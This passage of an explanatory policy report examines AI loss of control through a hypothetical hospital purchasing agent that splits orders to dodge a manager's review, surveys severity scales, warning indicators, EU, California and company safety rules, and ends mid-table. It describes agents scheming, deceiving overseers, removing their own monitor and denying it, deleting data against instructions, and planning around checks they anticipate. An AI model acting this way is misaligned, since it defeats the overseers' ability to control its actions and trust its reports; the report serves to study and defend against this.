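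*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4% when agents had up to ten turns instead of four. For failures caused by errors building up over many steps, the share rose from 62.9% to 80%. Longer interactions give an agent more chances to go wrong, even if it plans only its next action.

Other researchers have varied foresight itself but measured how well the agent performed. Qian and colleagues' simulator test measured success at the task. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which comes closest in method, describes a test on games that keeps the planner the same and changes only the source of its forecasts. Every source produces the same kind of table, showing possible actions and their predicted results a fixed number of steps ahead. The test measures whether better forecasts lead to better moves.

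*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats lookahead depth as a number that researchers can set. It proves that, in the worst case, the reward lost by looking only k steps ahead grows in proportion to H/(k + 1), where H is the length of the task. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task in advance, and finds no consistent difference in accuracy. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, found that agents that committed only to short plans made fewer failed attempts. They call this "safety", although the failed attempts were mistakes in the task and did not involve agents escaping control.

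The missing experiment could combine *Mind-Studio*'s method with the rules and forbidden actions of *The Missing Boundary*. Researchers could put the purchasing agent in a simulated hospital where a manager reviews every order above $50,000. Every version of the agent would have the same language model, instructions and permissions. At each step, it would receive a table of possible orders with forecasts of what would follow, looking 1, 5 or 20 steps ahead depending on the version. A control version would receive a table of the same length filled with irrelevant forecasts, to rule out an effect of the amount of text. The researchers would count how often each version split an order to avoid the manager's review.

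They could also test a version whose 20-step forecasts covered prices and deliveries but left out the manager. If forecasts made agents split orders more often only when they included the manager's refusals, that would be good evidence that predicting oversight leads agents to evade it. If the increase were the same without the manager, some other effect of the forecasts would be responsible. Foresight might even make the agents safer, for example if the forecasts showed an auditor discovering the split order and cancelling it.

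The experiment would be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each version, fewer than the 250 that Ying and colleagues did for each condition of their follow-up. The runs should cover many different scenarios, because repeating one scenario 200 times would mostly measure the effect in that scenario.

The hardest part would be controlling what the agent foresees. A language model that isn't given useful forecasts may still make its own, and one that is given good forecasts may not use them, as happened with some models in Qian and colleagues' test. Researchers could check whether the agent uses a forecast by changing it and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. They would have more control over an agent with an explicit planner like MuZero's, because they could limit how far ahead it searches. But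 they would first have to build one that could do a purchasing agent's job.

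## Scales and warning signs for loss of control

An experiment can establish that an agent broke a rule, but the people who run the agent also have to judge how serious the breach is and decide what to do next. Several frameworks are meant to help with this, and applying them to the hospital's purchasing agent shows how differently they work.

Suppose that in March the agent simulates a year of possible orders and buys the gloves with the lowest predicted cost, as the staff intended. In June it starts a stockpile that nobody requested, because a larger stock prevents shortages in its simulations. In September its plan includes another $400,000 worth of gloves. It predicts that the manager who reviews orders above $50,000 would refuse, so it places eight orders of $50,000 each.

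### Measuring loss of control by its cost

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

To find out what researchers mean by the term, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four policy definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Stix and colleagues used this cost to measure both axes, and converted it to a score:

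score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
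| Systems that manage power grids cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI draws the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A cyber-defence system locks administrators out of vital services | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Automated production that people struggle to stop causes decades of economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
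| An AI system releases a virus that kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity goes extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cost less than $1.4 billion and are easy to contain. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation to set their threshold. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

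Each scenario has the same score on both axes, so all 12 lie on one straight line. Readers therefore can't use the graph to distinguish a brief disaster from a mild problem that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues recommend further research on cases where severity and persistence differ. The bounded category is also broad enough to cover both a $3 billion theft and the deaths of more than two billion people.

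Some scenarios' classifications depend on rough assumptions. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of US adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, at a medical cost of $2,305 per person each year. If the rise were only 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would be classified as a deviation.

Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of small scenarios that "loss of control" should not cover the AI incidents of their time. This inference is weak, since people who write about future dangers have little reason to describe small ones. But the distinction is still useful to governments deciding which incidents need a national response.

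The scale is much less useful for a hospital. If the whole $400,000 order were wasted, it would score 38, and 3,500 hospitals would have to make the same mistake to reach the threshold. Stix and colleagues give a very similar example of a deviation, in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase and it bought the item without asking. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, but leave open how to recognise them.

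### Seven indicators and six levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to identify such warnings. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence analysts used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would suggest trouble if it occurred, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. The framework has seven indicators, shown here with possible signs of each at the hospital.

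| Indicator | What the agent does | Possible sign at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues the wrong goal while appearing to follow instructions | The reasons it gives for an order don't match its forecasts |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | It sends its oddest requests to the least careful manager |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs, including by leaving things out | It reports different stock levels to buyers and auditors |
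| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | It returns to old habits after an update meant to end them |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access or other resources beyond its limits | It opens an account with a supplier without permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | It stays with one supplier after that firm's prices rise |
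| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or careful in use | It checks with staff less often each month |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine these indicators into a scale of warning levels.

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any indications.
- **Level 1:** indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator.
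- **Level 3:** incidents in real use form a consistent pattern, or two indicators occur together.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in one case, and there is evidence of concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** the means of control have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is large enough to affect national security.

The levels are meant to help organisations agree on responses before a crisis, as the UK's terrorism threat levels do. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't assign a response to each level. They only describe a threshold beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures, so a hospital would have to write its own plan. Staff might check every order for a month at level 2, let the agent recommend orders but not place them at level 3, and switch it off and have buyers take over at level 4.

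It can also be hard to tell which level applies. In a 2025 case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident, this would be level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which together with the concealment and harm suggest level 4. They don't make clear whether a case must meet all the criteria for a level or only some. Stix and colleagues classify the same incident as a deviation.

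Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or real use, but take no position on the current level. Much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, and Uuk and colleagues questioned the validity of tests like these. The indicators are therefore more useful as a list of things to investigate than as proof that an agent has a hidden goal.

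In the purchasing example, the June stockpile might be a case of goal misgeneralisation, or the agent might just have overestimated the risk of a shortage. The September orders are a clearer sign of scheming, because the agent planned around the manager's review. But because each order is within the limit, the staff would see this only if they connected the eight orders or read the agent's forecasts.

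### What people need to stay in control

Both frameworks assess the AI system or the harm it causes, whereas Chin and colleagues examine the people involved. They define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and their four requirements can help a hospital work out which part of its organisation is failing.

**Setting goals.** People can lose the ability to choose and change their goals if an AI system leads them to overestimate what they can achieve or to replace a useful goal with a worse one. The hospital's managers might start judging purchasing by how rarely the gloves run out, because the agent reports that figure, and forget that they also wanted to save money.

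**A working control loop.** The control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening can be too slow. A monthly spending report could show the June stockpile weeks after it began. Even a correct decision would then come too late if the supplier refused returns.

People overseeing an agent need **enough capacity to respond**, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. This capacity includes speed and reach as well as power, because many small problems can overwhelm people who could deal with one large one. The manager could easily have reviewed a single $400,000 order, but to catch the split version, they would have to examine the small orders too, and there may be hundreds.

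**Aligned sub-goals.** The goals of an organisation's parts must fit its overall goals and one another. Chin and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. At the hospital, a stockpile might serve the purchasing department's goal of never running out but use up money and storage space that other departments need.

These requirements can reveal a problem as early as March. The agent is doing what the staff want, but passive loss of control may already be weakening their decisions and their ability to take over. A manager could test this by asking the buyers to do the purchasing for a week without the agent.

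However, the framework sets no threshold. Most organisations have late reports and departments with conflicting goals, so a hospital that applied the framework strictly would find failures everywhere. It can help people decide what to repair, but not how urgently.

### The three moments compared

The September 2026 definition of loss of control from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no scale or list of signs. It roughly requires that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The split order qualifies if losing any one of these abilities is enough, because the review limit no longer constrains the agent's spending, but not if people must lose all three, because the staff can still switch the agent off.

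| | March: simulates orders | June: builds a stockpile | September: splits an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three degrees of harm** | No event | Deviation | Deviation |
| **Seven indicators** | None | Possibly goal misgeneralisation | Scheming, if staff discover the plan |
| **Four requirements** | Possibly weaker human decisions and capacity | Misaligned sub-goals | Too little capacity to review orders |
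| **UN panel's definition** | No loss of control | Doubtful, since staff can still redirect the agent | Loss of control on the broad reading |

None of these frameworks counts simulation alone as a warning sign. This is reasonable, because an agent may simulate futures as part of its assigned work, such as saving money. But an overseer may then discover that an agent's simulations are dangerous only by seeing the results.

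The degrees of harm also don't distinguish the stockpile from the split order if both waste the same amount of money. Yet the split order is much more worrying, because it shows that the agent will plan around its supervisors. An agent with access to something more dangerous than gloves could do far more harm with the same habit.

The broad reading of the UN panel's definition separates the two, but it also covers many trivial failures. Stix and colleagues make this criticism of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which uses similar wording. Taken literally, the code's wording could cover a model that cheats on a test, because the user could not direct it reliably. They argue that the drafters probably meant something more serious.

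### When the agent expects to be watched

An agent that predicts its overseers may avoid the behaviour they are looking for. Suppose the hospital starts checking for several equal orders placed on the same day. If the agent's world model includes this check, its planner will favour orders of different sizes, spread over several days and suppliers, so the stockpile keeps growing without the warning sign.

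Monitoring provides much weaker evidence when the agent anticipates the check. Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that their agent is splitting orders, and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check would catch a splitting agent 90% of the time, a month without alarms lowers the probability to about 2%. If the agent anticipates the check and gets caught only 10% of the time, a month without alarms lowers it only to about 18%.

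Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They cite experiments in which models behaved better when they seemed to know they were being tested, and warn that one-off tests will not be enough for future systems. They also note that level 4 systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. They recommend continuous monitoring after deployment. This would give an agent fewer chances to act unobserved, but an agent that expected the monitoring could plan around that too.

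The objection is weaker for agents that forecast badly or write openly about their plans, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Overseers can also use evidence that an agent can't easily change. For example, an employee who counts the boxes in the storeroom will find too many gloves even if the purchasing agent disguised its orders. But this evidence appears only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

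### Limits that work whatever the agent intends

Stix and colleagues propose restricting what an agent can do, so that safety depends less on detecting its intentions. Ideally, they would base safeguards on a system's capabilities and propensities, but researchers don't agree on which of these could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills they consist of, or what level would be dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether an AI system must be able to copy itself to escape and survive on its own.

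Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things that people can change now.

The **deployment context** is the system's task and setting. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. The hospital might let its agent order gloves but not blood products, because a mistake with those could quickly kill someone.

**Affordances** are the resources and opportunities through which an agent can affect the world, such as internet access or a connection to a supplier's ordering system.

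**Permissions** are the actions that people authorise the agent to take with those affordances. For example, an agent that can open a supplier's website may have permission to read prices but not to buy.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the affordances and permissions that its task requires. In their example, an agent that manages someone's email doesn't need general internet access, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them. It can see when its user is busy without seeing the details of each appointment. The user can approve each email before the agent sends it.

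The purchasing agent could likewise read approved suppliers' catalogues without having access to the web, and cancel draft orders without having permission to delete their records. The hospital should also consider what the agent could do by combining permissions. For example, a $50,000 limit on each order doesn't limit total spending if the agent can place any number of orders.

A limit on total spending would close this gap. Suppose the hospital uses $25,000 worth of gloves a week, and its bank blocks glove payments above $60,000 a week unless a manager signs. The agent could then add at most $35,000 worth a week to its stockpile. Buying an extra $400,000 worth would take 12 weeks instead of one day, and an employee who counted the stock every four weeks would find the excess before it passed $140,000.

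The bank's limit works equally well whether the agent buying gloves is scheming, has misjudged demand or has a software fault. Stix and colleagues stress that solving alignment would not prevent every malfunction. In one case they describe, users asked older GPT models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and got an explanation of the word "distribute". A purchasing agent that confused two products in this way could cause a lot of trouble without having any goal of its own.

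This is a strong reply to the objection about timing, but people still need to anticipate what the agent might do. The $50,000 review limit was also a restriction on permissions, and the agent found a way around it. People have to choose limits that account for the workarounds a planner might find, and enforce them somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents weren't allowed to use the internet freely, but they found flaws in the system meant to stop them.

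Tight limits also make an agent less useful. A weekly limit of $30,000 would slow the stockpile much more, but in a bad flu season the hospital might need $40,000 worth of gloves and have to wait for a signature. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen such limits as AI systems improve, and warn that a more capable system might persuade people to grant it more permissions. The purchasing agent could use its forecasts to show managers how many shortages a higher limit would prevent, and the forecasts might be accurate. The hospital could require someone outside the purchasing department to approve any increase and to consider what the agent could do with the money if the forecasts were wrong.

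Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will be enough in the long run. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if it were misaligned or malfunctioned. From then on, they argue, every deployment risks a loss of control, and one is very likely to happen eventually.

That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the annual chance of losing control stayed at 1%, the chance of it happening at least once in a century would be about 63%. If the annual chance began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of it ever happening would not exceed about 2%. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't show that it can't keep falling. They recommend trying to stay out of the state of vulnerability and, if that fails, combining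 limits with testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

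## What laws and company safety frameworks require

A hospital can limit what its purchasing agent buys, but it usually has no say in how a technology company trained and tested the agent's model. Laws in Europe and the United States now place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies have also written their own rules. The European rules come closest to describing an agent that has both foresight and its own goals, but they leave the most important decisions to the companies.

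### Loss of control in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the proposal to forbid long-term planners a year earlier, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted its safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Companies that don't sign must comply in some other way.

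Every provider that signs the code must assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

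An appendix lists model features that could lead to these risks. The 14 capabilities it lists include "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", as well as operating autonomously and evading human oversight. The ten propensities include misalignment with what people intend, collusion with other AI systems, "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to goal modification. A third list covers the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, also connects systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools.

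The purchasing agent that split its glove orders fits these lists quite well. It planned a year ahead, pursued a stockpile nobody had requested and could place orders without a signature. But the lists are only factors for providers to consider, and they set no limit on planning ability. A provider could also test planning in one experiment and resistance to goal changes in another, and neither would show whether the model uses its plans to protect its goals. The code also requires providers to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. Providers could use these scenarios to study planning and resistance together, but they don't have to.

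### What a provider must do

A provider that follows the European Commission's code goes through roughly these steps.

1. **Write a framework.** The provider describes its tests and safeguards, and estimates when its models will reach new levels of risk. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model.
2. **Identify the risks.** The provider considers the four required risks and looks for others.
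3. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** If they are not, the provider may not go ahead. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report to the AI Office**, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
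6. **Keep watching the model after release.** The provider must report serious incidents and, for its most capable models, normally update its report every six months.

The fourth step depends on "risk tiers", which each provider sets for itself, so two providers could get the same test results and reach opposite decisions. A tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although it can also take propensities into account. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached.

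The provider must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. Suppose a provider decides that a model is too dangerous if it evades human review in more than 2% of simulated purchases, and the model evades no reviews in 100 runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the provider cannot rule out that the model is over the limit. To rule that out, it would need about 150 runs with no evasions.

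More runs would not help if the model recognised the simulation and behaved well only there. The code requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. It also requires tests whose results hold outside the laboratory. Researchers may not yet know how to meet that second requirement for loss of control, since none of the studies in Uuk and colleagues' audit earned a "reasonable" rating on it. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prioritise tests of deceptive behaviour over tests that ask models about themselves. They also warn against neglecting other risks for which the evidence is stronger.

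The code is meant to keep commercial interests from determining what counts as acceptable. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management and to put a senior executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring it. This should make it easier to stop a profitable project, but both the committee and the executive still work for the provider.

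### Which models are covered, and who enforces the rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting say they expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. They recommend raising the threshold or considering other factors, including what a model can do.

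The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act that, during the first year, the AI Office talked with providers about compliance, and that most of these providers had signed the code.

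Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to test them, and order providers to reduce a risk. The law firm WSGR describes these powers in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The rules also cover general-purpose models used inside AI agents, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

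The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A provider's explanation of why its model is safe can be long and technical, and it is a weak safeguard if nobody at the AI Office has time to challenge it.

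### What the code would have required in July 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the rules, although it happened a few weeks before the European Commission could enforce them. Under the Commission's code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

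These deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI found evidence of the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened the nine days between the break-in and its discovery, which a reporting deadline could not have done. The code calls for providers to monitor released models, including the models' hidden reasoning.

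Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which exposes a larger gap. The code requires a full assessment at least before a provider puts a model on the market, and lighter tests during development at points the provider chooses. Providers must also stop developing or using a model if they determine that its risks are unacceptable, which could cover internal use. But a provider that never releases a model may never have to send the AI Office a report on it.

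Near misses can also fall outside the reporting deadlines. For example, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy emails secretly but never ran them, so it caused no serious incident. A provider that follows the code doesn't have to report such a case within a fixed number of days, but it should consider the case when it reviews its safeguards and may have to update its report on the model.

### California and New York

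Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU code as legal frameworks that address loss of control. They also mention the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Such risks explicitly include a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

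Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

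The second kind could cover agents that plan ways to evade their supervisors before anyone gets hurt. A GPT-6 Astra agent came close to fitting this description in October, when it removed its own monitor and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI could still argue that the agent made a mistake, or that one missing monitor did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the agents mostly tried to deceive an automated grader and nobody was physically injured.

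SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the EU code. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. Penalties are much smaller than in the EU, at up to $1 million per violation.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to describing a self-directed goal. It counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if no user had requested it and it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law much more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

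The original wording would have been broader but harder to apply. Agents constantly do things no user specifically requested, and developers would have had to decide which of these actions indicated a serious danger. California's focus on deception and evasion gives developers something more definite to look for, but it might not cover an agent that openly pursues the wrong goal while nobody is paying attention.

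### The companies' own frameworks

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before these laws required them to. Most frameworks name a dangerous capability, describe a level at which it would become a serious concern, and commit the company to safeguards at that level. Companies often revise their frameworks, so a threshold in one version may not appear in the next.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework deals with foresight most directly. Chin and colleagues summarise the risk it addresses as models that could undermine human control. The framework describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning" (reasoning about how to reach a goal). At the first level, a model understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company tests for this with tasks that require stealth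 or knowledge of the model's own circumstances. The suggested safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitor would not be enough.

The first safeguard works only if a model has to write down the reasoning that matters, and GPT-6 Astra can solve substantial problems without doing so. A company would therefore need to test both how well its models can plan without writing down their reasoning and how well they can hide what they do.

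Meta's 2026 framework focuses on how the company could lose its ability to understand and oversee its systems. According to Chin and colleagues, its examples of capabilities that could lead to this include autonomous AI research, awareness of tests and monitors, and "selective monitor-adaptive behaviour", in which a model changes what it does depending on the monitor. The purchasing agent would show this last behaviour if it split orders only when it predicted that a manager would review them. Testers could detect this by running the same task with and without a visible monitor and comparing the results.

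xAI's 2025 framework treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk, the other being malicious use. It measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). These are easier to test than a plan to escape oversight, but a model can score well on both and still pursue the wrong goal. NAVER, a South Korean technology company, reviews its models for loss of control whenever their performance improves substantially.

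In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, but did not set thresholds for them as it did for hacking and biological weapons. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI introduced the monitoring rules described earlier, under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot quickly show that a serious alert is false. These rules depend on what agents do, so OpenAI can apply them without first deciding how capable a model is.

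Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model became able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision. Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version in February 2026.

In all of these frameworks, the company sets the threshold and decides whether its own model has crossed it. The company knows the model best and can change a bad test within days, but if it fears losing to a competitor, it has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. The EU code also leaves the first decision to the company, but the Commission can now run its own tests on the model and order changes.

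### Planners that are not general-purpose models

The EU's rules for providers and California's SB 53 concern large general-purpose models, but many agents that simulate futures are small and specialised. The Dreamer agents that found diamonds in Minecraft each trained for nine days on a single graphics processor. Even at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a processor would complete fewer than 10²¹ in that time, less than one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A hospital could train a similar agent to manage its supplies or steer a delivery robot without coming near either law's threshold.

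The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI may also apply to such a robot, but the EU has postponed them. According to the European Commission, they will take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, such robots fall mainly under ordinary product-safety law.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) examine this gap in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They observe that rules for language models mostly deal with what a system produces, while rules for agents deal with what it may do. World models also raise the question of whether the simulated environment is accurate enough for its purpose.

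Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that underestimates the risk of skidding in the rain. A vehicle trained in the simulation learns to drive too fast, and it still scores well if its developers test it in the same simulation. The error can then spread to every system trained or certified with that model. They conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating world models for safety-critical uses, and they want regulators to keep requiring real-world tests.

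The brief divides world models into renderers, which produce images of a world, simulators, which reproduce how it behaves, and planners, which choose actions. But it advises against setting a capability threshold for each type, because developers already combine all three in single systems and could design around the thresholds. It recommends that safeguards depend on where and how people use the system, and become stricter as it gets closer to acting in the physical world. The same planner would therefore face far more restrictions in a hospital corridor than in a video game. This resembles Stix and colleagues' advice to control deployment context and permissions.

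Zhang and colleagues also recommend a time-stamped record of what a machine perceived, what it inferred about its surroundings and what it did. This would help investigators assign responsibility after an accident, but it would be much less useful for finding a bad goal, because the record need not include the plans the machine considered and rejected. If the hospital's robot took a longer route, the record might show that it had correctly detected an empty corridor, but not that its planner had given a higher score to a route without cameras. A rule for planners could also require developers to keep the leading alternatives and their scores.

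The brief is mainly concerned with flawed simulations, privacy, liability, military use and the power of a few large companies, and says little about agents that pursue their own goals. It does describe a passive loss of control, in which an organisation gradually forgets how to do a job without the system. Its recommendations include public money for simulation tools and data, and it calls rigid regulation premature. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs the world-model company World Labs, and the Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The brief discloses these ties, which are a reason to look for independent support for its advice on regulation.

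### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Regulators could also limit how much an agent does between human checks, whatever its size or purpose. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes this as a safeguard against human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes.

Osogami accepts that training computation was a useful guide for older language models, most of which had similar designs. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of text fragments it learned from. For Meta's Llama 3.1, this gives

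6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

which is about four times the EU threshold. But an agent may get much of its planning ability from computation it performs after training, for example by searching through thousands of possible plans. A limit on training would not capture this.

Limiting the computation used during planning would be difficult too. Researchers know less about how this computation affects ability, and many copies of an agent can search for plans at the same time. An agent can also save the results of one search and use them in the next. Some agents train themselves on the plans they find and can then repeat those plans with very little computation.

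Osogami therefore proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without supervision. He assumes developers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a weapon, so the remaining danger comes from long combinations of harmless-looking actions. In the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row without supervision if there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk. After T actions, it must stop or continue under a person's supervision. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

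If the hospital's purchasing agent were limited to five orders, it would have to stop after spending $250,000 of the $400,000 it had planned for extra gloves. A manager would then see five orders of exactly $50,000 each.

The result depends on what counts as an action. If the developer let the agent submit a batch of orders as a single action, all eight orders would fit within the limit. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects outside the agent, but leaves the exact choice open. A regulator would have to check the list of actions closely, because a developer could raise the effective limit by grouping actions differently.

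Groups of agents are even harder to limit. If OpenAI had allowed each of the 1,200 agents on the message board 100 actions, together they could have taken 120,000. Osogami would count the connected actions of cooperating agents as one structure and limit its total size. If no central program coordinates the agents, he would have them report their actions to one another. The agents in July communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, so they could easily have broken a rule that relied on their own reports. Osogami acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

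The evidence for extending the limit could also be misleading. Suppose one in every 10,000 sequences of nine orders causes serious harm. A regulator who examined 1,000 such sequences would find no harm about 90% of the time, and might then allow sequences of ten. If hospitals ran a million of these, about 100 would cause serious harm even if the rate stayed the same. An agent could also behave well on purpose until the limit was long enough for its plan. Osogami recognises that agents may behave harmlessly in tests, but a rule based on past behaviour only partly avoids this problem.

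The laws, frameworks and proposals differ in how directly they address each part of the danger.

| | Foresight | Self-directed goals | Autonomy | Permissions | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
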